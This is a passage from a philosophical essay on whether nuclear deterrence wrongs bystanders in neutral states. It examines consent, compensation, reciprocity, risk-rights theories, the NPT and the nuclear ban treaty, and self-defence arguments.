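Douglas Lackey argued that nuclear deterrence is wrong because of the danger it creates for people outside the states that practise it. His earlier utilitarian case against deterrence compared how many people were likely to die under different policies. Lackey (1985), in *Immoral Risks*, offered a "deontological critique" for people who do not think those numbers settle the matter. He aimed it at finite deterrence, in which a state threatens nuclear retaliation only for a nuclear attack on itself. Extended deterrence, which also uses the threat of nuclear war to protect allies, is harder to defend, and Lackey pointed out that it could be wrong even if finite deterrence were permissible.

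Lackey noted that Paul Ramsey, who came up with the babies-on-the-bumpers analogy, denounced threats against cities in 1961 but was applauding threats against military forces by 1968. Targeting military forces instead of cities would still leave the farmer in Brazil exposed to the smoke.

In *Moral philosophy and nuclear deterrence*, a review of Kenny's book, Lackey (1986) agreed with Kenny that a killer can commit murder through reckless disregard for life, without intending anyone's death. But he denied that an act is murder just because it makes a later murder more likely. Firing one small nuclear weapon might start an all-out war, and he called that risk "real and morally weighty", but he did not think it made the first shot murder. Deterrence is even further from murder, since nobody has fired anything. The farmer's complaint is therefore not that anyone is murdering her, and she needs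 a standard for judging risks.

By 1985, philosophers and lawyers had worked out several tests of whether a risk to bystanders is fair. A risk might be fair because the people exposed to it consent, because they will receive compensation, because they impose similar risks in return, or because everyone draws on a common pool of risks for equally serious reasons. It might also matter whether the agent creates a danger or deflects an existing one.

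### Consent and compensation

Consent is the most familiar of these standards. McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, gives the example of exposing someone to radiation in an experiment, which is permissible if she consents but otherwise wrong. Nobody has asked the farmer to consent to nuclear deterrence, and she has no vote in the states that practise it. Whether her government could accept the risk for her is a separate question. Lackey saw growing public opposition to American missiles even in allied countries.

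The lack of consent can't be enough to condemn deterrence, because drivers do not ask pedestrians for permission either. McCarthy argues that a person need not ask for consent if the good at stake already justifies the risk and asking would be too hard. For example, if you are on holiday and I suddenly need a little of your medicine to save my life, I may take it without tracking you down. Nuclear states could similarly say that they cannot consult billions of people, but they could consult other governments. In any case, the excuse works only if something else justifies the risk.

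Compensation might make a risk to bystanders fair. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), which Lackey cites, Robert Nozick considered letting people do anything to one another if they paid full compensation afterwards. One of his worries was that people would live in fear. If anyone could break your arm as long as they paid you afterwards, you would be afraid even if nobody ever did it, and payments to people with broken arms would not compensate you for that fear.

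No nuclear state pays the farmer for living with the risk or promises to pay her for a lost harvest. After a major war it probably could not pay, and many of the people it owed would be dead. But it could pay people in neutral countries in advance, with a yearly sum equal to the burden of the risk. McCarthy measures that burden by multiplying the harm by its probability, so a 10 percent chance of a ten-unit harm is as great a burden as a certain one-unit harm. The state could instead fill their granaries, which would also make them safer. Deterrence as states practise it therefore fails this test, but states could do much to correct this while keeping all their warheads.

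Nozick thought that people who forbid a risky activity must sometimes compensate those who lose by the ban, but only when most people engage in the activity and would find it hard to do without. A community that stops an epileptic from driving, for instance, should make up for the disadvantage. He did not think we owe anything to a man whom we stop from playing Russian roulette on strangers. A defender of deterrence might argue that neutral states would have to compensate the United States for disarming. But deterrence does not seem to meet Nozick's condition, because few states pursue security with nuclear weapons, though all of them need security.

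### Reciprocity

Reciprocity of risk comes from tort law, which lets people sue over injuries. In *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, Fletcher (1972) argued that victims have a right to compensation if they were injured by a nonreciprocal risk, meaning one greater in degree and different in order from any they impose on the person who injured them. Two pilots who fly in the same area endanger each other about equally, so only a negligent pilot has to pay for a collision. People on the ground do not endanger aircraft, so a plane's owner must pay if it falls on someone's house, however careful the pilot was.

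The English case of *Rylands v. Fletcher* fits the same pattern. A landowner's new reservoir burst into a disused shaft and flooded a neighbour's coal mine, and the courts made him pay although only his contractors had been negligent. On Fletcher's reading of the case, the result would have been different in textile country, where the neighbours would have had reservoirs of their own. The two superpowers were like neighbouring mill owners in that respect, and the farmer is like the mine owner.

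Lackey took Fletcher's idea as a general account of when it is fair to impose a risk. He counted five states that practised deterrence in 1985: China, the Soviet Union, the United States, Britain and France. They had 1.617 billion people, or 33 percent of the world's population. The other two-thirds faced the risk without imposing a similar one in return. A householder who dislikes the planes overhead is free to buy a plane and impose the same risk on others, but Lackey added that the nuclear states were doing all they could to stop other countries from doing the equivalent.

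Lackey had gone further in 1975, arguing that refusing to share nuclear weapons violates Kant's categorical imperative, which tells us to act only on principles that we could will everyone to follow. That conclusion shows why reciprocity can't be all that matters. If Brazil built its own missiles, the risk would be more reciprocal because farmers in Iowa would be in danger too. But the Brazilian farmer wants less risk, and she would gain nothing from endangering them and would probably be in more danger herself.

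Failing Fletcher's test is also not enough to show, as Lackey concludes, that deterrence is wrong. The test settles who should pay for an injury, and Fletcher applies it to activities the law allows, such as flying, blasting and crop dusting. But it is easier to accept planes over our houses because an airline can pay for the damage. Deterrence is more like a flight that could destroy the whole town, the airline and the courts in one accident. The promise to pay would then be worth little, and the town would have a much better case for stopping the flights.

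Fletcher excuses people who could not have known of the risk they were creating. Before the nuclear winter papers appeared in December 1983, governments could plausibly have claimed this excuse for the effect of smoke on the climate, though not for fallout or the collapse of trade. Afterwards, they could say at most that the size of the smoke's effect was uncertain.

Fletcher (1986), looking back on his article, described his principle as Kantian and contrasted it with the utilitarian approach of judging whether a risk is reasonable on balance. Some who reject the utilitarian approach do not accept his alternative either. Slavny (2024), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, finds no compelling moral basis for Fletcher's principle, and thinks it matters more which party could have avoided the risk and who benefits from it. Keating (2000), in *Distributive and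 Corrective Justice*, argues that tort law should be more concerned with sharing the burdens and benefits of risky activities fairly. Either view would still help the farmer, because she cannot avoid the smoke, the nuclear states could avoid making it, and most of the protection their weapons give them does not extend to her.

### A common pool of risks

Strict reciprocity would make ambulances hard to justify, because they endanger other drivers more than those drivers endanger them. In *An Anatomy of Values* (1970), the legal philosopher Charles Fried took a more flexible view, in which people who deal with one another contribute to a common pool of risks and each may draw on it for serious enough purposes. An ambulance driver may draw more than an equal share because any of us might need an ambulance.

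Protecting a country from attack is certainly a serious enough purpose for drawing on the pool. But the nuclear states try to prevent others from drawing on it as they do, so it's doubtful that the pool is held in common.

They might reply that they have also contributed something. Lackey called it frivolous to suggest that the United States had contributed to everyone's safety by not starting a preventive war, an attack on a rival before the rival becomes more dangerous. The United States had considered such a war with the Soviet Union in 1948 and 1954 and with China in 1964, and had decided against it mainly for military reasons. Even if the reasons had been moral, it would deserve no special credit, just as a driver deserves none for staying sober.

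A more plausible reply is that deterrence has kept the peace between the great powers and so made the farmer safer too. If so, she has benefited from the pool and her complaint is much weaker. Lackey took this kind of reply seriously. In his review, he criticised Kenny for dwelling on how terrible a nuclear war would be while hardly discussing how likely it was with or without deterrence. The farmer's complaint depends on the same comparison, because a policy that lowers her own chance of starving is hard for her to reject.

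### Creating a risk and deflecting one

Governments that practise deterrence often say that the danger already existed and they are only trying to keep it away from their people. Two cases in Thomson's *Killing, Letting Die, and the Trolley Problem* (1976) show why this might matter. In both, the Russians have launched a nuclear weapon at New York. President Harry can save the city only by deflecting the bomb onto Worcester, a smaller city in Massachusetts. President Irving can save it only by dropping an American bomb on Worcester. Most people think Harry may act and Irving may not.

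In both cases, Worcester is destroyed and New York is saved. So if the common judgment is right, it matters whether a government creates a threat or moves one, and the number of deaths can't explain why.

Lackey suggested that people may be more sympathetic to deflecting a risk than to creating one partly because they assume that creating a risk brings more evil into the world. He thought this assumption was false because, if we may deflect a risk at all, it should be as permissible to move it from two people onto five as from five onto two. That reason is doubtful, since many people who would let Harry send the bomb from New York to Worcester would be appalled if he sent it the other way. The cases of Harry and Irving are better evidence against the assumption, because Irving creates a threat and Harry deflects one, yet they do equal harm.

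Deterrence falls between the two cases. Dworkin's imaginary device that bounces incoming missiles onto Switzerland is very close to Harry's choice. An arsenal of thousands of warheads is more like Irving's bomb, since much of the smoke over Brazil would come from fires that the deterring state had started. But Irving is certain to destroy Worcester, while the deterring state hopes never to fire. The state creates a risk of a new harm, which is easier to justify than causing that harm but harder to justify than redirecting a danger that somebody else created.

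Thomson thinks it also matters what claims people have against being harmed. The course notes *Thomson, Killing, Letting Die, and the Trolley Problem* (2022) give her example of a runaway trolley heading for five track workers, who know their job is dangerous and earn extra pay for it. The driver could turn the trolley towards one person having lunch at a picnic spot that the mayor has guaranteed is safe. In this case, it may be permissible for the driver to let the five die. Nobody has guaranteed the farmer's safety, but she did not choose a dangerous job or receive extra pay for one. Citizens who support deterrence for their own protection are more like the track workers, so they have a weaker claim than the farmer to be spared the dangers of deterrence.

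### Deterrence and driving

A defender of deterrence could say that we accept many risks to strangers, and that driving kills people every year while deterrence has not yet led to a nuclear war. To compare the two, Lackey supposed that a nuclear winter would kill 200 million people outside the United States and that American drivers kill 20,000 people a year. At that rate, driving would take 10,000 years to kill as many people as one nuclear winter. He did not think anyone could honestly believe that deterrence would last that long without a catastrophe.

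If $q$ is the chance of such a war each year, the expected number of deaths outside the United States is $200{,}000{,}000 \times q$. This equals the 20,000 deaths from driving when $q$ is 1 in 10,000. If $q$ is any higher, deterrence has a higher expected death toll than driving.

A nonconsequentialist will want to know something else, because nobody suffers the total. What each person can object to is her own chance of dying. On Lackey's population figures, 4,655 million people lived outside the United States, so each had on average a yearly risk of

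$$q \times \frac{200}{4655}.$$

At an assumed 1 percent chance of war a year, the average outsider's annual risk of dying from a nuclear war would be about 1 in 2,300. The 20,000 deaths from driving among 234 million Americans gave the average American a risk of about 1 in 11,700 of being killed by a driver. The outsider's risk would therefore be about five times as high.

| Source of the risk | Expected deaths a year | Yearly risk to each person exposed |
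|---|---|---|
| American drivers | 20,000 | 1 in 11,700 |
| Nuclear war, if the yearly chance is 1 in 10,000 | 20,000 | 1 in 233,000 |
| Nuclear war, if the yearly chance is 1 in 500 | 400,000 | 1 in 11,600 |
| Nuclear war, if the yearly chance is 1 in 100 | 2,000,000 | 1 in 2,300 |

The two ways of counting can give different results. If the yearly chance of war is between 1 in 10,000 and about 1 in 500, deterrence causes more expected deaths than driving but puts each person at less risk, because it spreads the danger over about 20 times as many people. Lackey's remark about 10,000 years therefore does not show that the farmer is worse off than an American pedestrian, which would require a yearly chance of war above about 1 in 500.

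These figures depend on the assumed 200 million deaths. If little smoke reached the stratosphere, far fewer people might die. If war starved 5 billion of today's roughly 8 billion people, a 1 percent yearly chance of war would give the average person about a 1 in 160 risk of death each year. Lackey's outsiders also include Soviet citizens and others whose governments practised deterrence, so the average risk for true bystanders could be higher or lower.

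Driving is certain to kill somebody, while deterrence may never kill anyone, but an example from Lackey makes this difference seem less important from the point of view of the people at risk. A sadistic dictator gives a group of 100 people a choice. He can draw one of their names from a hat and execute that person, or he can draw one of 100 numbers and execute everyone if it is 54. Each of them has a 1 percent chance of dying either way, and Lackey sees little reason for a prudent person to prefer one option to the other.

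Even so, it seems wrong to ignore how many people are at risk. McCarthy imagines that Smith wants to save money by dumping a noxious chemical. Dumping it in a pond would give one neighbour a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, while dumping it in a river would give each of a million people a 1 in a million chance. The river puts each person at less risk than the pond puts the neighbour, but somebody will probably die. McCarthy thinks that if using the pond is impermissible, so is using the river, because the rights of a million people combine into a stronger constraint. He admits that nonconsequentialists have no settled theory of how this works. If he is right, a nonconsequentialist should start with the individual risks in the last column of the table, but the expected deaths still matter.

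Driving also does better on the other tests. Most Americans in 1985 drove or rode in cars, and they endangered one another to a similar degree. They could vote on speed limits, and an injured pedestrian could sue. So deterrence could be less fair than driving even if it exposed each outsider to the same risk.

### Whether a right against risk would forbid ordinary life

All this assumes that people can object to a risk even if it never harms them. But someone who turns on a gas stove puts the neighbours at some risk, and the farmer endangers others when she drives to market. If everyone had a right not to be put at risk, we could hardly do anything. Nozick thought this was a serious difficulty for theories of natural rights. Peter Railton (1983) doubted that Lockean theories could deal with it, and Dennis McKerlie (1986) argued that no adequate theory of rights could.

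Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, sets out the problem as a dilemma. If any chance of breaking a moral rule makes an act wrong, no act is permissible, but if an act is wrong only when it is certain to break a rule, every act is permissible.

McCarthy thinks we do have a right that others not put us at risk, and that the objection mistakenly treats rights as absolute. If I take your medicine to save my life, I infringe your right to it, which is why I owe you a replacement, but I am still permitted to take it. He thinks we may infringe a right if the good this does sufficiently outweighs the burden on the right's holder. A small risk therefore needs only a small justification. The pleasure of a Sunday drive justifies a one in a million chance of killing Jones, who lives by the road. Speeding usually needs a much better reason, such as getting an injured person to hospital.

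This raises a puzzle about a man who plays Russian roulette on Jones with a million-chamber gun. He imposes the same risk as the Sunday driver and gets the same pleasure, but most people think what he does is wrong. McCarthy says that anyone who thinks so can add that intended harm is harder to justify. The addition would not affect the farmer, who is in the same position as Jones when the Sunday driver goes past.

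McCarthy argues against the view that people have a right only against high risks. It would be hard to say where high risks begin, and the distinction would serve no purpose if small risks need so little justification anyway. The view would also make it hard to explain why Smith may not use the river, since a one in a million risk would infringe nobody's rights.

The farmer's risk of 1 in 2,300 a year is more than 400 times the risk Jones faces from one Sunday drive, so it needs a much stronger justification. McCarthy's theory leaves open whether national defence is strong enough justification. It does imply that if deterrence impermissibly infringes the farmer's rights, she or others acting for her could use proportionate force to prevent it. A neutral state might then be entitled to sabotage an empty missile factory, provided that doing so would make its people safer.

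Tenenbaum avoids the dilemma differently. He thinks that moral rules apply to intentional acts and that risk changes which act a person is performing, and he would not multiply harms by probabilities. In his example, a truck driver could save days by crossing a field where children often play out of sight. If the risk to the children is significant, the driver may not cross, even to bring food to people in a famine. At harvest time, when the children have to stay away, the driver must cross to deliver the food. On this approach, keeping hundreds of missiles ready to launch within minutes could be a different act from keeping a few warheads in storage, and a rule might forbid only the first.

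Sven Ove Hansson, a philosopher of risk, judges risks by whether people exchange them fairly. In *The Ethics of Risk* (2013), he holds that everyone has a right not to be put at risk, but that this right gives way if the exposure is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to the person's advantage. This explains well why we may drive, since even a pedestrian who never drives eats food that came by road. It is much harder to find such a system that includes both the farmer and a missile crew in North Dakota. She may benefit somewhat from peace between the great powers, but Hansson also requires the system to be equitable, and it probably isn't if a few states hold the weapons while everyone else is exposed to the fallout.

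### What the farmer loses if there is no war

If war never happens, the farmer never loses a harvest to nuclear weapons, so it may seem odd to say that anyone has wronged her.

Lazar (2017), in *Risky Killing*, gives two reasons why it is not. One is that exposing people to a risk can show disrespect. He imagines a demolition worker who blows up a building although there is an 80 percent chance that somebody is inside. By going ahead, she treats avoiding an innocent person's death as worth at most 1.25 times the profit from the job. If the chance were 1 percent, the limit would be 100 times the profit. This reason is weaker against a government that is trying to prevent an invasion, because preventing an invasion matters much more than the profit from clearing a site.

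Lazar's other reason, that people have an interest in security, seems to fit the farmer better. On his view, someone who avoids wrongful harm only by luck isn't secure. Even if I am never harmed, I have less control over my life if my survival depends on your luck. Lazar uses this to argue that a killing is worse if it was more likely in advance, but the interest in security matters before anyone dies. As long as the missiles are ready, the farmer's survival depends on nobody misreading a radar screen.

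John Oberdiek, whom Lazar cites, bases a right against risk on autonomy. He compares imposing a risk on someone to laying a trap in her path, which removes a safe option even if she never steps there. This is persuasive for a factory that pollutes one of two streams. The farmer's case is less straightforward, because deterrence leaves her free to plant what she likes, but she can't escape the danger by moving anywhere else on Earth.

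In *Dominating Risk Impositions* (2022), Kritika Maheshwari and Sven Nyholm argue that some risks wrong people by subjecting them to domination, which roughly means being at the mercy of someone else's unchecked power. A large volcanic eruption could darken the sky over Brazil, as a nuclear war could. Even if the two were equally likely, a farmer there would have no complaint against anyone about the eruption. Nuclear weapons differ because a few governments decide how many there are, how quickly they can be launched and what would count as a reason to use them.

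If domination is the problem, making the weapons safer would help the farmer but would not fully answer her complaint. She would still have no say in the decisions that put her in danger and no way to hold those governments accountable. Her position would be better if her own government had freely agreed to the arrangement and could withdraw from it.

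## Checking whether neutral states have accepted the risk

Nobody can ask every Brazilian whether they accept the risk from nuclear deterrence, but we can check whether Brazil's government has accepted it. Governments often accept risks for their citizens, for example when they approve a dam or an airport. If neutral states have accepted the risk from the great powers' arsenals, their citizens may have a weaker complaint about it. The main evidence that these states have accepted it is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which almost every state has joined.

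### The Non-Proliferation Treaty as a bargain

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) came into force in 1970 and has 191 parties. Five of them (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) count as nuclear-weapon states because they tested a nuclear device before 1967. The rest promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, Article VI commits all parties to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament, though it sets no deadline. Austria (2026) called this exchange the "foundational bargain" in a statement to the treaty's latest review conference.

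The bargain is better evidence of acceptance than silence. The non-nuclear states knew about the five arsenals, signed a treaty that did not abolish them at once, and gained some assurance that their neighbours would not build bombs. But agreeing not to do something is different from agreeing that others may do it. Suppose one resident of a street owns dogs and promises to find them new homes, while the other residents promise not to get any. The others have at most agreed to put up with the dogs for a while, which does not include agreeing to be bitten.

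The treaty also covers only some of the danger. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, so no state has accepted the risk from those four arsenals by signing it. Brazil objected for decades that the treaty discriminated between states and joined only in 1998, so its signature could not have accepted any risk on behalf of a Brazilian farmer in 1985. The governments that joined in 1970 did not know about nuclear winter, so they did not accept that risk by joining, just as a patient who agrees to an operation does not accept a risk of blindness that nobody knew about. The parties' decision in 1995 to extend the treaty indefinitely is better evidence of acceptance, because the climate findings were well known by then.

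Any party may leave the treaty on three months' notice. But if Brazil left, it would only gain the freedom to build its own bomb, and smoke from other countries' nuclear wars would still reach it. David Hume made a similar point in "Of the Original Contract" (1748) against the idea that people consent to their government by not emigrating. He compared them to a man who was carried aboard a ship while asleep and can leave only by jumping into the sea.

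### Whether the promise to disarm still counts

Arsenals are much smaller than in the 1980s, but the reductions may have stopped. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. In May, the NPT's review conference ended without an agreed outcome for the third time in a row, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The immediate cause was a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the United States insisted on the sentence and Iran rejected it.

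The draft had already lost much of its section on disarmament. According to the United Nations, the deletions include references to the urgency of disarmament and to a successor to New START, as well as the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not entitle anyone to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely. Anyone who reads the treaty as permanent acceptance of the five nuclear states' arsenals has to deny that principle. Flatoff and Kimball found that these five states, despite their disagreements, worked together to remove specific commitments to reduce their weapons.

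The nuclear states deny that they have broken their word. On 1 May, the United States (2026) told the conference that Article VI is "not a selective obligation" and "not an aspiration". It pointed to thousands of weapons it had eliminated since the 1990s and blamed Russia and China for the lack of progress. Two days earlier, the American official Christopher Yeaw had cited President Trump's desire to move towards "eventual worldwide elimination" (Yeaw 2026, *Statement by the United States to the NPT Review Conference*). China's Sun Xiaobo replied to American calls for joint talks: "Attempts to shift the responsibility for nuclear disarmament to other countries will lead nowhere." Russia's delegate complained that a large group of delegations had come only for "settling political scores".

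These replies are about who is failing to keep the promise, which presupposes that there is one. An opinion piece from InDepthNews attributes a blunter closing remark to the United States: "This is called the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, not the nuclear disarmament treaty". That remark would come closer to claiming a right to keep the weapons, but the United Nations' account of the closing session does not include it.

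The Americans have a point, because Article VI is a duty to negotiate, and honest negotiations can fail. In 1996 the judges of the International Court of Justice unanimously took the stricter view that states must also bring the negotiations to a conclusion, but no state can do that alone.

But acceptance can expire even if nobody has acted in bad faith. Suppose you let a neighbour keep gunpowder in his shed while he looks for somewhere safer. If he has searched honestly for 56 years and found nowhere, he has not deceived you. You can still ask him to get rid of the gunpowder, because you agreed to a temporary arrangement.

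The political scientist Thomas Doyle, in *Reviving Nuclear Ethics* (2010), thinks that what non-nuclear states should do depends partly on how they interpret the nuclear states' intentions. If the United States means to disarm and is keeping its weapons only to prevent their use in the meantime, tolerating the delay is justifiable as long as that remains true. If its intentions are narrowly self-interested, continued compliance starts to look like complicity in undermining the treaty. Non-nuclear states would then have to hold the nuclear states to account, despite being much weaker.

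The nuclear states' failure to disarm does not entitle other states to build weapons. A state's promise not to build them also protects its non-nuclear neighbours, who have broken no promise to it. A Brazilian bomb, for example, would endanger farmers in Argentina. So the failure to disarm could end Brazil's acceptance of other states' arsenals without releasing Brazil from its own promise. Governments may not continue to see it that way. After the conference, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned the nuclear states that they were wrong to count on others' restraint while neglecting their own obligations.

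### Allies who ask for protection

Some governments actively support nuclear deterrence. IALANA (2026), an association of lawyers opposed to nuclear arms, quotes Germany telling the same conference that it must concentrate on strengthening deterrence and defence within NATO and the European Union. Flatoff and Kimball describe several western European states defending the presence of American nuclear weapons on allied soil. Finland and Sweden, which stayed out of military alliances throughout the Cold War, joined NATO in 2023 and 2024 after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Their decisions to join are probably the best evidence that a well-informed democracy can think nuclear protection worth the danger.

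In 1985 Lackey saw much more reluctance. Britain and France had built their own nuclear forces, and France had withdrawn its forces from NATO's command in 1966. He took this to show that neither country relied on the American deterrent, and thought they most feared a superpower war fought over their territory. Opposition to new cruise missiles was growing in Belgium and the Netherlands, and Greece was considering leaving the alliance. Italy had accepted its missiles easily, but he attributed this to political disorganisation rather than popular support.

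Some of this evidence is weak. Britain and France may have distrusted American protection, but they responded by practising deterrence themselves. Greece stayed in NATO, and Belgium accepted its missiles. Lackey's examples do show that a government can accept a risk that many of its citizens oppose. A German who voted against the missiles at least lost a fair vote, which gives her some reason to put up with the result. The farmer in Brazil had no vote, and so does not have that reason. Similarly, if everyone on the north bank of a river votes for a dam that might burst, the people on the south bank have not accepted the risk.

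### Neutrality in law

The law of war gives neutral states rights. A 1907 convention declares their territory inviolable, so armies may not march across it, but its drafters did not have in mind smoke drifting in from a war between other states.

In 1994 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The Pacific state of Nauru argued that neutrality protects a state from damage that drifts across its borders as well as from troops. In its 1996 advisory opinion, the Court held that the principle of neutrality applies to every international armed conflict, whatever weapons the parties use. It noted the argument that this rules out any weapon whose effects cannot be contained within the warring states, but did not adopt that view.

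The judges then split seven to seven on the main question, and the president's casting vote decided it. The Court held that using or threatening to use nuclear weapons would generally violate the law of armed conflict, but said it could not determine whether this was true in an extreme case of self-defence, with a state's survival at stake. It declined to rule on the policy of deterrence.

The opinion therefore gives the farmer no clear legal claim against foreign smoke, and certainly none before a war. But it does count against treating neutrality as silent acceptance of the risk, because a state that stays out of a war keeps its legal right to be left alone, even if the belligerents choose weapons that are hard to contain.

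In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States carried out 67 nuclear tests between 1946 and 1958, filed cases in the same court against all nine nuclear states for failing to negotiate disarmament. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the Court's compulsory jurisdiction, so the other six cases went no further. In 2016 the Court dismissed the remaining three without considering whether the accusation was true. The Court found that no legal dispute had existed at the time of filing, because the Marshall Islands had not made its complaint clear enough for the other states to be aware of it. The judges split eight to eight in the British case, and the president again cast the deciding vote.

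These cases make it hard to infer anything from the lack of successful lawsuits. A neutral state may have won no lawsuit either because it doesn't object to the risk or because most of the states it would sue don't accept the Court's authority over them.

### What the prohibition treaty's members say

The objection has been plain since July 2017, when 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), which entered into force in 2021. According to Maloney (2025), in *TPNW 3MSP*, it was the first treaty to ban the possession, use and testing of nuclear weapons completely. Brazil signed it the day it opened for signature. Vindobona's *Five Years of the Nuclear Weapons Ban* reports that by the treaty's fifth anniversary in January 2026, 74 states had ratified it and another 25 were in the process of joining. Together they make up just over half of the UN's members.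 Neutral states are divided. Austria and Ireland are members, but the Swiss government decided in 2024 not to join for the time being.

The campaign for the treaty had focused mostly on what nuclear weapons do to people. In 2023 the treaty's members also began to stress that other states' deterrence threatens the members' own national security. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor records that they appointed Austria to coordinate a consultation on these concerns.

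The Austrian diplomat Alexander Kmentt (2025) summarised the resulting report in *Security Risks Emanating from Nuclear Weapons*. According to his summary, no region would escape the effects of a nuclear war, and there is more evidence about those effects than about the stability of deterrence. The argument is that because deterrence can fail and nobody knows whether it works, governments should be prudent and seek to eliminate the weapons. Speaking for Austria at the members' meeting in New York in March 2025, Kmentt asked what kind of security nuclear states were offering, and "security for whom?" (Austria 2025).

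The 73 states then party to the treaty adopted a similar declaration. UNA-UK's *TPNW states reject nuclear deterrence as a legitimate security strategy* quotes them as saying that nuclear weapons threaten "the existence of all states", including those that firmly oppose deterrence. At their first review conference, which ended on 4 December 2026, the parties condemned "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts, doctrines and policies", according to Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports that they also agreed to set up an international mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing, but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it.

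A world without nuclear deterrence could also fail, through a large conventional war or a race to rebuild the weapons, and nobody knows how likely that is either. To support abolition, Kmentt's argument needs to compare the two dangers. But Austria may refuse its consent without showing that abolition is safer, just as a patient may turn down a treatment without proving that it wouldn't work.

In another 2025 statement, Austria said that deterrence holds "the whole world and future generations hostage". Its 2026 warning that people on every continent could become "collateral victims" is more accurate, because people in neutral states are bystanders rather than hostages.

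No nuclear state has joined the treaty. *Our Responsibility to Do More to Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026), a statement to the December conference by the American group Arms Control Association, told members that the treaty had not put enough pressure on those states. The treaty has done little so far to get rid of nuclear weapons, but it is much more useful for judging whether states consent to the risk, because about half of the world's governments have now said no to it. The others have not all accepted it. Some are nuclear states or their allies, but a state may also stay out because it doubts that the treaty will do any good.

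### What a government can accept for its citizens

The Marshall Islands is also a real case of a government giving up its citizens' claims. Under an agreement that took effect in 1986, the United States provided 150 million dollars in full settlement of all past, present and future claims from its nuclear tests. A tribunal set up under the agreement later awarded the islanders more than 2 billion dollars, most of which it could not pay. The people of Bikini sued in American courts and lost because their government had settled.

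International law allows this with good reason, since states could hardly make peace if every citizen could reopen the terms. But although the settlement ended the islanders' lawsuits, few people would say it made the tests fair to a family who could never go home.

A guardian's powers may be a better model for which risks a government can morally accept for its people. A mother may agree to a risky operation for her son because he stands to gain from it, but she may not let a neighbour test fireworks beside his bed for the neighbour's own benefit. On this view, the German government has more authority to accept the risks of deterrence for Germans than the Brazilian government has for Brazilians, because Germans get more of the protection. Many governments were also unelected when they joined the NPT, so it is doubtful that they could give up anything on their people's behalf.

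The same doubt is less of a problem for the prohibition treaty, even though some of its members are not democracies either, because an objection needs less authority than a waiver. The farmer has a claim not to be endangered unless someone with the right to waive it for her has done so. She still has that claim if her government says nothing or speaks without her authority.

### Benefiting from the peace

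Neutral states may have benefited from deterrence even if they never agreed to it. In *Morality and Nuclear Weapons* (Roberts 2023), the former weapons laboratory director Michael May writes that deterrence, with other policies, prevented nuclear war between the superpowers and kept their proxy conflicts limited. He points to Western Europe, Japan and South Korea, which became or remained democratic and prosperous under American protection. May does not think that this is enough to make the policy moral. His examples are also all American allies rather than neutral states. People in Vietnam and Angola, where the superpowers backed opposite sides in long wars, had much less peace.

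Suppose the farmer in Brazil did benefit, perhaps because a third world war would have ruined her export trade. Nozick gave a reason to doubt that benefiting commits her to anything. In his example, your neighbours set up a public address system and take turns spending a day entertaining the street, and you have enjoyed listening from your window. He thinks you don't have to give up a day when your turn comes, because you never asked for the broadcasts and could hardly avoid hearing them.

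The political philosopher George Klosko replied in 1987 that people can owe a fair share of the burden of providing some goods even if they never sought them. Physical security is one such good, because almost everyone needs it. Peace between the great powers is surely more like physical security than like music in the street. But Klosko required that the good be worth what each person has to contribute, and that the scheme's burdens and benefits be shared fairly. Neutral states could say that they have already done their share by giving up nuclear weapons. Even if they have a duty to contribute more, it doesn't follow that they have consented to whatever dangers the scheme's managers choose to create.

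If deterrence does make the farmer safer, that benefit weakens her complaint, but it doesn't mean that she or her government has consented to the risk. If a stranger bruises your arm while pulling you out of the path of a lorry, you have little to complain about, even though you never agreed to the bruise.

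## Deciding whether defence or a lesser evil can justify the risk

If neutral states have not accepted the risk, the nuclear states owe the farmer in Brazil some other answer. They could admit that endangering her is wrong on its face but argue that they are justified, like hikers who break into a locked cabin to survive a blizzard. This kind of justification has limits, since the blizzard would not entitle the hikers to force the cabin's owner out into the snow.

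Some defenders of deterrence appeal to a right of self-defence. Others offer a lesser-evil justification, that giving up the weapons would be far worse.

### Self-defence and national defence

People may use lethal force against someone who is trying to kill them. Thomas Donaldson's "Nuclear Deterrence and Self-Defense", from the 1985 *Ethics* symposium, takes up this right. Self-defence permits force against an attacker. If a gunman fires at you from a crowded bus, you may fire back at him, but you may not blow up the bus and kill the other passengers. Nuclear threats are hard to justify as self-defence because they mostly endanger people who have attacked nobody.

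Self-defence permits some risk to bystanders. You may shoot at the gunman even if the bullet has a small chance of hitting a passenger. So the question is how much danger a nation may impose on the farmer to defend itself.

Kavka thinks a state may impose a good deal of risk. He finds Dworkin too strict in requiring a state to be able to show the people it puts at risk that they benefit from deterrence on the whole. We quarantine people with contagious diseases without showing that confinement is good for them, and we let people own cars without showing that every non-driver gains. Kavka thinks it is enough if the benefits to some groups sufficiently outweigh the losses to others.

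Neither example quite fits the farmer. A quarantined patient is the source of the danger, even if he is not to blame for it, and a non-driver still benefits from the roads. The farmer poses no danger to anyone in Chicago, and her only benefit is whatever general peace brings her.

Kavka also changes an example from the philosopher James Sterba, who compared the deterrer to a gunman who will shoot you unless you hand over your money. In Kavka's version, you stole the money from the gunman, and he needs it for an emergency operation to save his child's life. Kavka thinks it is then no longer clear that the threat is wrong. This is plausible, but partly because you stole the money. If the gunman pointed his gun at your neighbour to make you pay, the operation would be a much weaker excuse.

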